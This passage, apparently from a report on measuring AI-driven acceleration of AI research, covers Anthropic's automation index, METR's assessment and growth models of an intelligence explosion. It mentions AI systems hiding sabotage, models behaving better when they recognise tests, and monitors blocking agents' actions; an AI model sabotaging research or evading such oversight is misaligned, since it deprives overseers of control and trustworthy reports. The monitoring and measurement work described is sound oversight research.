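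Greenblatt prefers a demanding definition of a "fourfold" gain, under which AI is as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast without AI, including thinking and attending meetings. Having four times as many employees would be worth much less, because they would have to divide up the work. Someone who would need four times as long to do last week's tasks without AI may also have gained much less than fourfold, for the same reason as the researcher with her charts. Greenblatt guesses that the gain by his definition was about 1.55 times. If he believed it was fourfold, his median forecast for an automated coder would move from four years away to about 1.3. The poll therefore matters a great deal, but Anthropic has published very little about it.

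His formula for the speed of research on algorithms is

R = L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is the speed-up in labour and C is the growth in computing power for experiments. If L is 4 and C stays at 1, R is about 2.1. Greenblatt attributes two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs, which faster workers don't speed up. Overall progress is therefore (2/3)R + 1/3, or about 1.75 times its former pace. To double it, R has to reach 2.5, which takes a labour speed-up of about 5.3.

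Other estimates are higher. As Greenblatt understands it, the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would require a speed-up of about 8. He also quotes Anthropic's statement that doubling progress would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe", or about 40 if the observed gain is 4. The last column of the table gives the exponent on labour that would produce each figure with the rest of Greenblatt's formula unchanged.

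| Estimate | Labour speed-up needed to double progress | Exponent on labour |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, Redwood Research | 5.3 | 0.55 |
| AI Futures Project | about 8 | 0.44 |
| Anthropic | about 40 | 0.25 |

Greenblatt describes his formula as a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model with somewhat different constants, so those two estimates are not independent. Anthropic's figure is harder to interpret because the company has not published the model behind it. Anthropic may think computing power matters far more than labour, or its staff's "fourfold" may overstate the gain, in which case the figure of 40 is inflated in the same way. Under Greenblatt's formula, a genuine fortyfold speed-up would make progress more than five times as fast.

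Greenblatt is unsure of the exponent and finds both 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible. Doubling progress would take a 3.7-fold speed-up with the first value and a 21-fold speed-up with the second. Timing programmers more carefully would not narrow that range, because the exponent depends on the extent to which better thinking can replace experiments. An AI company could learn more about the exponent by giving some research teams extra computing power and others extra staff. The formula also leaves out the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, and Greenblatt trusts it only for increases of less than about thirtyfold.

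With his central values, a labour speed-up of 1.55 makes AI progress about 18 per cent faster. METR's respondents reported gains in value of 1.4 to 2 times. If those gains were real and AI researchers gained as much, AI progress would be 14 to 31 per cent faster. By the earlier arithmetic, a change of about this size can take more than a year to become detectable in test scores, so AI could already be speeding up its own development by a fifth without anyone being able to tell from the scores.

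## Evidence from records kept inside AI companies

If AI is already speeding up its own development by a fifth, AI companies could find out long before the speedup appears in test scores. They know whether a person or a machine did each piece of work, how much computing power each experiment used, and what their unreleased models can do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies.

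Unreleased models alone can leave outsiders months behind. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026 and had not released by early November. People outside the company could not have added them to a public index.

### Fourteen proposed measurements

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists fourteen things that companies could record. Some concern how much research AI does and how fast AI is improving. Others concern oversight, meaning how well people understand and control the research, since AI may produce more work than staff can check.

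| Measurement | What it tracks | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | Whether AI could do parts of the work | Real research is messier, and answers may leak into training data |
| Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | Whether people still add anything | Results depend on the people and tasks chosen |
| Planted sabotage | How much of it the company's checks catch | An AI told to sabotage may act differently from one that chooses to |
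| Misalignment tests | How prone a model is to cheat or deceive | Models may recognise a test and behave better |
| Computing power needed for a fixed result | The pace of AI progress | Gains may come from larger training runs |
| Staff surveys | Reported use of AI and gains in speed | People misjudge their speed and forget tasks they no longer do |
| AI's part in major decisions | Who shapes training runs and releases | Staff may play down AI's role, and its advice may be bad |
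| Time-tracking software | Whether researchers now direct and check AI instead of doing the work | Priorities can change for other reasons |
| Defects in AI's work | Errors under each level of human review | Reviewers may be better at spotting human mistakes |
| Real sabotage attempts | Their number and severity | AI may hide them, and confusion can look like sabotage |
| Number and performance of researchers | Whether fewer people can do the research | Hiring also follows funding and the job market |
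| Uses of computing power | A shift towards running AI inside the company | Customer demand and efficiency gains also shift it |
| Computing's share of research spending | Machines replacing labour | Dearer chips raise it too |
| Permission lists | What AI may do without human approval | Practice may differ from the written rules |

Only the measure of how much computing power a fixed result requires directly tracks the overall pace of progress, and a company can improve on that measure simply by growing. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times larger. A company that moved from the small runs to the large ones would have seen the transformer's advantage quadruple without any AI system doing research.

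Spending is easier to record but harder to interpret. A company that spends $8 billion a year on computing for research and $2 billion on everything else has a computing share of 80 per cent. If chip prices double and it buys the same number of chips, the share rises to 89 per cent, although AI has taken over no more work. If internal AI agents use a growing part of the company's computing power, automation is a better explanation for a rising share than expensive chips or larger training runs. Comparing the agents' use with the computing power used to serve customers helps to separate automation from ordinary business growth.

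The number of researchers could even rise as AI automates research. When AI takes over some tasks, the people who do the remaining ones become more valuable, so a company might hire more of them until AI can do those tasks too. An observer waiting for job cuts as a sign of automation would then see teams grow for most of that period.

Most of these measurements also come late, because they record automation that has already happened. Those that reveal most about how a company works, such as how it uses computing power and what part AI plays in major decisions, are among the most commercially sensitive. In 2024, many leading companies stopped publishing how much computing power they used for their models' main training runs. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore suggest confidential reports to governments, possibly combined into industry-wide totals.

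### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype measure, the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a six-level scale that Epoch AI developed, from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

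Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of its work AI had done, based on internal records that included Slack messages. In August 2026 Claude led 26 per cent of the work. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured work had reached AL5.

Sources differ on where the share started. Mint gives less than 1 per cent in February, while Chan and colleagues, in their paper on the intelligence explosion, give 1 per cent in March. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, says only that it was effectively nothing at the start of the year. Mint and Chan could both be correct, since the share could have risen from just under 1 per cent in February to 1 per cent in March. The starting month affects the estimated growth rate. If the rise from 1 to 26 per cent took five months, the share doubled about every 33 days,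 and if it took six, about every 39 days. Neither rate can last, since two more doublings would take the share past 100 per cent.

The models that rate the work could bias the index. If they rate one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4, and exactly 90 per cent of the work is at AL3 or above, a measured AL4 share of 26 per cent corresponds to a true share of about 19 per cent. February's figure was very low, though, and the same error would have pushed it above 1 per cent unless little work was at AL3 then. A constant error therefore can't account for most of the rise, but a change in the raters or in how staff write about their work might. People who don't know the models' ratings could check this by rating a sample from each month.

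A harder problem is that AI changes which work a company does. For this reason, a commenter on Redwood Research's blog called the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure. A company might do 100 tasks a month, all led by people, and then give AI another 35 that nobody would have bothered with before. AI would then lead 26 per cent of the 135 tasks, but people would still lead all the work they led before. The new tasks may be valuable, or they may resemble the charts in the earlier example, which the researcher made with AI because they had become easy to make.

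Anthropic also disclosed that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August. An automatic monitor checked every action before the agents took it and blocked about one decision in 47,000. With more than a billion decisions that month, that comes to over 21,000 blocks. A stricter monitor would block more even if the agents behaved no worse, so the count can't be compared with another company's. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and people saw about 50 of them.

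In one sample week in July, safety work received about 6 per cent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research, and about 12 per cent of the portion used for AI-driven research. These figures matter because automation might speed up capabilities work more than safety work. They cover only one week, so they can't show whether safety's share is rising or falling.

### From automated work to faster progress

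If the work that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, Anthropic's research would go at most 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because AI also speeds up work at AL3, or smaller, because people have to supervise the agents. A small rise in the share of work that Claude leads can matter far more near the top of the scale, where going from 98 to 99 per cent would double the maximum speed-up from 50 times to 100. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn about the case where AI does nearly all the work and one human task, such as setting the direction of research, holds back the rest. Automating that task could greatly accelerate progress while hardly changing the measurements.

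Anthropic has already hit a bottleneck of this kind. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the company's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before, though the real productivity gain was unclear. Human review of that code became the new constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

OpenAI reported in a September 2026 post on research acceleration that, by its own measurements, it has an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. But people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully, so the success rate alone would overstate how independent the agents are. Chan and colleagues also report that GPT-6 fails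 some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's term "intern" describes the tasks that a system can do, while Anthropic's term for work that Claude "leads" describes how people and AI divided the tasks actually done. The companies defined these similar-sounding terms separately, and comparing them can't show which company is further ahead.

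### How much faster Anthropic is moving

The best evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

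Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the numbers behind this judgement. Scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals, to explain the gap.

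This partly revises the public scores, which suggested that Claude Mythos Preview was an outlier and that progress had continued at roughly its earlier rate. METR could include models that Anthropic had not released. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change in the rate, but that the unreleased ones rule this out. Adding the latest of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. One company's internal models can't show that the whole field is accelerating, but they show how an outsider could miss an acceleration at the company furthest ahead.

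Benchmarks may also exaggerate the acceleration. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the acceleration might be limited to tasks that software or a language model can grade. AI might not be improving as fast at work with vaguer goals.

The technologist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In September 2026 he asked where the intelligence explosion was, and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. He had also used Claude to convert Mythos Preview's score to the public scale, which gave a less impressive jump than Anthropic's own. At least one older score in his graph does not match the public figure, so the conversion may contain errors. METR's later data weaken the case that Anthropic has not sped up, but they are not evidence against his reading of OpenAI's results, because METR studied only Anthropic.

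### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change at Anthropic. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, though it thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025.

If AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI, and thezvi says the card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. These findings are compatible with METR's, because METR's "twice as fast" includes speed-ups from every cause, not only AI.

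Anthropic had still told the public less than it knew. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. "Less than two" covers both 1.1 and 1.97, much as "unlikely" on the February staff survey covered both 5 and 45 per cent.

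Staff reported far larger gains in informal Slack polls and interviews. People using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI. A few months earlier, the average for Mythos 5 was half that. METR (2026) had already warned that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

Greenblatt's formula allows two explanations for why staff reported a twelvefold productivity gain when progress was only 1.7 times as fast. The first is that staff overstated their gains roughly threefold. With his central exponent of 0.55 on labour, a twelvefold speed-up would make overall progress almost three times as fast, and a pace of 1.7 would need a speed-up of only about 3.8. The second is that staff were right, but scarce computing power limited progress. With an exponent of 0.3, which Greenblatt also finds somewhat plausible, a twelvefold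 speed-up gives a pace of about 1.7. The comparison is rough because the poll covered the newest model, while METR's 1.9 is an average over a year. If computing power is the constraint, future gains in staff productivity would accelerate progress much less.

METR saw no significant bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further, and saw some signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outside researchers can't use it to choose between these readings.

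### Thresholds and baselines

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for automated research. As Chan, Padarath and colleagues quote it, the threshold is based on compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". OpenAI's framework instead sets its "High" level for self-improvement at the point where a model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant.

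Whether a company has doubled its pace depends on which years are used for comparison. A company that kept up with Epoch AI's public index after April 2024 was moving about 1.85 times as fast as before that date. If it then doubled that pace, it would be moving about 3.7 times as fast as before April 2024. Anthropic could therefore be just short of a twofold acceleration measured from 2025 and well past one measured from earlier years, though it would still have to decide how much of the increase to attribute to AI.

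METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described herself as a reader of its assessment, wrote that a "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's policy appeared to have been crossed.

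A company could cross such a threshold by doubling its pace and then get no faster, which would not be an intelligence explosion. To tell whether one had begun, a regulator would need to see the pace over several rounds of development.

In January 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, concluded that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. The problem of the last bottleneck helps explain why. If a company has automated 95 per cent of its research but the research has not sped up much, it looks the same whether AI will master the remaining tasks next month or never. The research institute RAND found in April 2026 that indicators for tracking an intelligence explosion in real time were missing.

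### Required reports and outside access

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues called on governments to consider requiring standard reports from AI companies on their AI research. They argue that existing rules either don't adequately cover AI used inside a company or don't specify what to report. California, for example, requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, but that description could leave out how much of the research those models do.

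The proposed reports would go to governments and outside auditors. They would cover the chance of an intelligence explosion, signs that one had begun, and the risk of losing control, including how companies supervise the AI systems that do their research and decide to deploy them more widely. The strictest rules would apply to companies with the most capable systems. Some of the paper's co-authors work for OpenAI or Anthropic, so the proposal comes partly from inside the industry.

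Chan and colleagues acknowledge in a note that "precisely operationalizing an intelligence explosion is tricky" and leave it for future work. Governments could still start collecting data before anyone agrees on a definition, since they can apply a threshold to old records later but can't recover records that nobody kept. They would need frequent reports, because Anthropic's index went from about 1 to 26 per cent in five or six months, and a yearly report could have missed the whole rise.

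Companies also have reasons to distort their figures. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that fear of regulation may lead companies to understate automation. A company that wants to attract investors may instead overstate how fast it is progressing. Anthropic faced both pressures in November 2026, when it was preparing to sell shares to the public. An auditor can check the figures only with access to the original records.

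Chan and colleagues therefore suggest placing independent auditors or supervisors inside some AI companies. They compare this with how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear plants, and with how a federal agency supervises banks. Anthropic has promised a voluntary version. It plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access to its systems and data comparable to what its employees have.

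METR's assessment gives some idea of what such access could achieve. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about fifteen employees, and read internal data on benchmarks, staffing and computing power. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use the company's models for free. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR's work began before the plan for embedded evaluators and was separate from it. He gave no findings from the embedded evaluators, but promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks.

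Anthropic could redact any non-public information from what METR published, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and say where they depended on redacted material. It also warned that much of that material had several plausible interpretations. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would help other companies go faster.

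That is a serious reason for secrecy, and it would apply equally to embedded evaluators. But a second team could analyse the same records without seeing METR's results and then publish its own estimate of the speed-up. If that estimate were also about two, the public would have more reason to believe the figure and still wouldn't learn how Anthropic achieved the speed-up.

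## Growth models fitted to research data

Even if METR is right that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, the pace could settle there, fall back or double again. Economists try to predict which will happen using growth models, which relate progress in AI software to the research behind it. Better AI systems supply more research labour, but each further improvement also takes more labour to find, and the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

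### Doublings that get shorter or longer

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with a toy example. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and after two papers its software is efficient enough to run two such systems on the same chips. If the next doubling of efficiency takes three papers, the two systems write them in a month and a half. If the doubling after that takes 4.5 papers, four systems write them in just over a month. Each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into eight months. If the number of papers needed instead triples each time, from 2 to 6 to 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down.

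Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but the loop speeds up if each doubling of software takes less than twice as much work as the last, and slows down if it takes more. The returns to research effort, r, are the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. In the example, r is about 1.7 when the work grows by half with each doubling of software, and about 0.6 when it triples.

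If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. That would normally be a coincidence, but Eth and Davidson suggest that people might keep growth close to exponential by slowing AI research when it seemed too fast and speeding it up when it seemed too slow, much as governments tightened and loosened restrictions during the Covid pandemic.

Software can still improve very quickly over a year when r is below 1. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. If r is 3 instead, the first five doublings take 30, 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

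### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues use an equation that economists developed to study innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ determines how much extra researchers help. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 41 per cent faster, which can happen if they duplicate each other's work. β determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a workforce of constant size adds the same amount to A every month, so the percentage growth rate of A halves each time A doubles.

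While people do the research, E depends on how many of them companies hire. Full automation makes it depend on A instead. If A measures how efficiently AI systems run, doubling A lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If A measures how efficiently companies train them, a higher A gives better researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues then have to assume that effective labour rises in proportion to capability, which they admit is questionable. In both cases E = kA, where k is a constant, and the equation becomes

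dA/dt = cA^(1+λ−β), where c = k^λ

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, cA^(λ−β). This rate rises as software improves if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1. Before the division, the equation is the earlier x′ = g·x^φ with φ = 1 + λ − β, which has the same form as some of the curves researchers fitted to world history.

The derivation makes large simplifications. It assumes that AI can do every research task, that neither data nor computing power for experiments runs short, and that each improvement speeds up research immediately. It also holds hardware constant and treats software as a single sector that gets no help from the wider economy. Chan and colleagues add that r must eventually fall below 1, because physics limits how good software can get on a given set of chips.

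### How small errors move the date

Chan and colleagues put numbers into the equation. Averaging the central estimates from three fields of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. The growth rate is ten times as high after log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5, doublings. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, in line with recent progress in training efficiency, and round up to nine doublings:

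4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

The paper stops there, but continuing the sum forever gives 4.5/(1 − 0.763), or about 19 months, so the equation reaches infinity only two months after progress becomes ten times as fast. The table repeats the calculation for a smaller and a larger value of λ − β. Chan and colleagues give only the 17 months and the 76 per cent. The other figures are new calculations from their equation.

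| λ − β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenfold speed | Infinity | Improvement in software by the time of tenfold speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93% | 60 months | 67 months | 10 billion times |
| 0.39 | 76% | 17 months | 19 months | 370 times |
| 0.8 | 57% | 10 months | 11 months | 18 times |

An error of a few tenths in λ or β can move the date by years. The slowest case is also doubtful given the figure in the last column, because software may reach its physical limits long before it is ten billion times as good. If λ − β is that small, acceleration might end before progress had sped up much.

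A reliable value of r would not determine the date, because r is the ratio of λ to β and the date depends on the difference between them. In the example, r is 1.39. It would also be 1.39 if λ were 1 and β were 0.72, but the equation would then reach infinity after 26 months instead of 19.

This matters because a λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually assume that it at most doubles the rate of progress. Chan and colleagues averaged estimates from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Ho and Whitfill had called earlier work unrealistic for giving a λ above 1, and hoped that the ratio would be more reliable than either exponent.

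The time until infinity is also proportional to the length of the first doubling. The 4.5-month figure comes from the 38-benchmark study's central estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year. With that study's fourfold figure, the model would reach infinity after 25 months, and with its twentyfold figure, after 12 months.

### Where the estimates of r come from

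Ho and Whitfill estimated r by comparing how fast AI software improved with how fast the number of research papers grew. Their central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Language models have the highest central estimate, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, both include values at which the feedback loop fades. If r were 0.73 and β stayed at 1.01, the nine doublings that take 17 months in Chan and colleagues' example would take about eight years.

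The result for language models is the most relevant, and its whole interval is above 1. But the interval doesn't account for the possibility that paper counts are a poor measure of research effort. For example, language models use residual connections, a design feature inspired by work on computer vision, but a count of papers about language leaves that work out. Adding every paper on computer vision would include a lot of irrelevant research. Either choice biases r if the number of papers wrongly left out or included grew at a different rate from the rest.

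Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's staff and spending on computing power between 2022 and 2025. The growth rates they used imply that staff numbers grew about 2.3-fold a year and computing about 3.7-fold. They gave computing two thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, so total research input grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency, the output, grew slightly more slowly, at about 3.0-fold a year, so r is about 0.96.

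That result depends on the estimate of software progress used. In Chan and colleagues' example, efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, which is more than sixfold growth a year. With that rate and everything else unchanged, r is 1.6. Two published estimates of the same quantity therefore put r on opposite sides of the threshold. OpenAI also builds on academic research, where staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly. Including academia would lower the growth of research input and raise r.

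All these estimates come from years when computing power was growing rapidly. Some new methods, such as the transformer, work much better in large training runs, so part of the progress credited to researchers may have needed the extra chips. If so, r would be lower in an explosion driven by software alone. On the other hand, the estimates could be too low because most studies of r ignore improvements that developers make after a model's main training, and because headcounts don't measure the value of an exceptional researcher.

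Nobody has settled how to measure A either. The existing estimates use training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers a company can run on its chips depends on how efficiently the AI systems run, and r may differ between the two measures. Neither measure captures everything people mean by intelligence. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably change little.

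Eth and Davidson collected Epoch AI's earlier estimates for other kinds of software, which range from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic problem. They consider these less relevant to modern AI than the estimate of 1.4 for image recognition. However, Ho and Whitfill note that chess has much better records of progress than the fields they studied, and its central estimate is below 1.

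The equation was designed for economies whose research workforce grows by a few per cent a year, and here it also has to work far outside the conditions in which economists have tested it. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI already has enough chips to run the equivalent of between 2 million and 200 million AI researchers, if systems as good as human experts cost no more to run than today's. Frontier companies currently employ thousands of people. With λ at 1.40, a thousandfold increase in labour would immediately make progress about 16,000 times as fast. The 17-month example avoids this absurd result by starting at today's pace, so it also leaves out any jump when automation arrives. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, a leading AI researcher, couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish.

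In a LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, another such model, a reader worried that people would mistake the formality of these estimates for evidence. That is a fair criticism of the dates, but the equation is more useful for showing which measurements would change the answer than for predicting when an explosion would happen.

### When experiments run short of computing power

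AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would have to run on roughly the chips that already exist. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) assembled data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily labour can replace computing power in research.

They analysed the data in two ways and got opposite answers. If useful experiments don't have to grow with the largest training runs, labour and computing power are substitutes, and more AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. If experiments do have to grow, the two are very strong complements, and extra researchers soon lack the computing power to test their ideas. Suppose a company has enough chips to run 100 experiments, each using 1 per cent of the computing power of its largest training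 run. If training runs and experiments both become ten times as large, the same chips can run only ten experiments. More efficient algorithms don't solve this problem by themselves, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs in the same proportion.

If labour and computing power are strong complements, the supply of chips eventually limits the pace of research, and even a high r can't produce an explosion. Ho and Whitfill also consider an intermediate case, in which extra labour always helps but less than extra labour and computing power together. An explosion then requires r multiplied by the weight of labour in research to exceed 1. They put that weight at about a third, so r has to be above 3, and all of their central estimates fall well short. Greenblatt's formula for the speed of research gives labour a weight of 0.55, which lowers the required r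 to about 1.8, just below the central estimate of 1.9 for language models.

How much complements would limit progress is also very uncertain. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a formula in which a number ρ determines how well labour can replace computing power. More negative values mean a tighter bottleneck. If ρ is −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress at most about thirtyfold. If labour and computing power have equal weight, the limit is 2^(−1/ρ), which is 32 for a ρ of −0.2, about 1,000 for −0.1 and 4 for −0.5. Epoch AI, which the article quotes, knew of no good estimate of how strongly experiments and ideas depend on each other. A thirtyfold limit would end the acceleration but still allow a year's progress in 12 days.

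The historical data can't show which of Whitfill and Wu's analyses is right. Researchers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones, which supports the optimistic analysis, but small experiments may be poor evidence of what works at much larger scales. Ho and Whitfill propose settling the question with experiments. A company could give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much software progress they make, or test whether methods discovered in small training runs still work in large ones. Few organisations could afford to carry the second test up to frontier scale.

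### Whether the loop already sustains itself

*The economics of recursive self-improvement* (July 2026), by Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors, looks for a condition, called self-sustaining acceleration, that must hold before software alone can cause an intelligence explosion. The condition is met when AI systems can keep speeding up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. According to Chan and colleagues, productivity gains from automation had not yet reached that threshold, but newer systems were probably approaching it. Whitfill and Wu are among the co-authors, so the paper isn't an independent check on their work.

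A company can get much faster without meeting the condition for a self-sustaining loop. Suppose its pace doubles while it keeps buying chips and hiring people. The loop is self-sustaining only if the pace would keep rising, rather than stay at the new level, after the company stopped adding both. METR's estimate for Anthropic can't distinguish these cases because Anthropic did not freeze its inputs, which no company has a commercial reason to do.

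### The time it takes to go round the loop

In the growth equation, each improvement speeds up research as soon as someone finds it, but developers have to train and test a new system before it can help them build the next one. In Chan and colleagues' example, the third doubling takes 2.6 months and the ninth about 16 days, while large training runs can currently take three months or more.

Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by Toby Ord of the University of Oxford, works out the effect of this delay. Ord calls the time needed to go round the loop once the generation time. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, A can still grow faster than exponentially, but it can't become infinite by any date, because only a finite number of generations fit in before then and each adds a finite amount.

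A modified version of the 17-month example shows the difference. In this version, AI researchers improve only when a new model arrives, which happens every three months. λ is 1.39 and β is 1, which keeps λ − β at 0.39. The researchers' output is constant between models, so software quality rises from A to A + 0.405A^1.39 in each generation. The table compares this with the original equation, starting from a quality of 1.

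| Months | Improvements help at once | A new model every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 13 | 5.2 |
| 18 | 1,900 | 18 |
| 24 | No value, because the equation reached infinity at 19 months | 109 |

The delay makes little difference in the first six months but a hundredfold difference after eighteen months. With three-month generations, growth still accelerates, but it does not become infinite at 19 months. The first new model is 1.4 times as good as its predecessor, and the eighth is 2.7 times as good as the seventh.

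Growth can reach infinity by a given date only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. Generations lasting 1 year, a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on add up to two years. If they instead last 1 year, a half, a third, a quarter and so on, their total length grows without limit, and growth can't reach infinity by any date, however large the improvement per generation. When generation times shrink fast enough, even small and diminishing improvements suffice, as long as their total grows without limit.

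Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but developing a better way to train models takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. Improvements that take seconds affect only a small part of what makes AI systems better at research, so he expects them to run out quickly if nothing else changes. He thinks progress could plausibly start out exponential at human speed, accelerate while generation times fall, and settle into a much faster exponential at machine speed before levelling off.

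Eth and Davidson give a reason to expect a large acceleration anyway. Better algorithms have repeatedly reduced the computing power needed for training runs and experiments, so AI researchers could keep shortening both. Ord's argument doesn't exclude this, since generation times can fall a long way without approaching zero. He warns that even a constant tenfold speedup could be dangerously fast, because each year would bring a decade of progress at the human rate.

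Ord's argument weakens what anyone can conclude from a measured r. Whether growth would reach infinity depends on the returns to research and the generation times at every level of intelligence, not only the levels researchers have observed. For example, something that grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 the next and 30 the month after never reaches infinity if the rate keeps rising by 10 points a month, though those first months look like the start of a curve that does. Ord still counts returns above the threshold as some evidence for an explosion. He also considers whether those returns are rising or falling and how much further generation times could shrink. He thinks measurements of intelligence are too rough to show which way growth will go when returns are close to the threshold.

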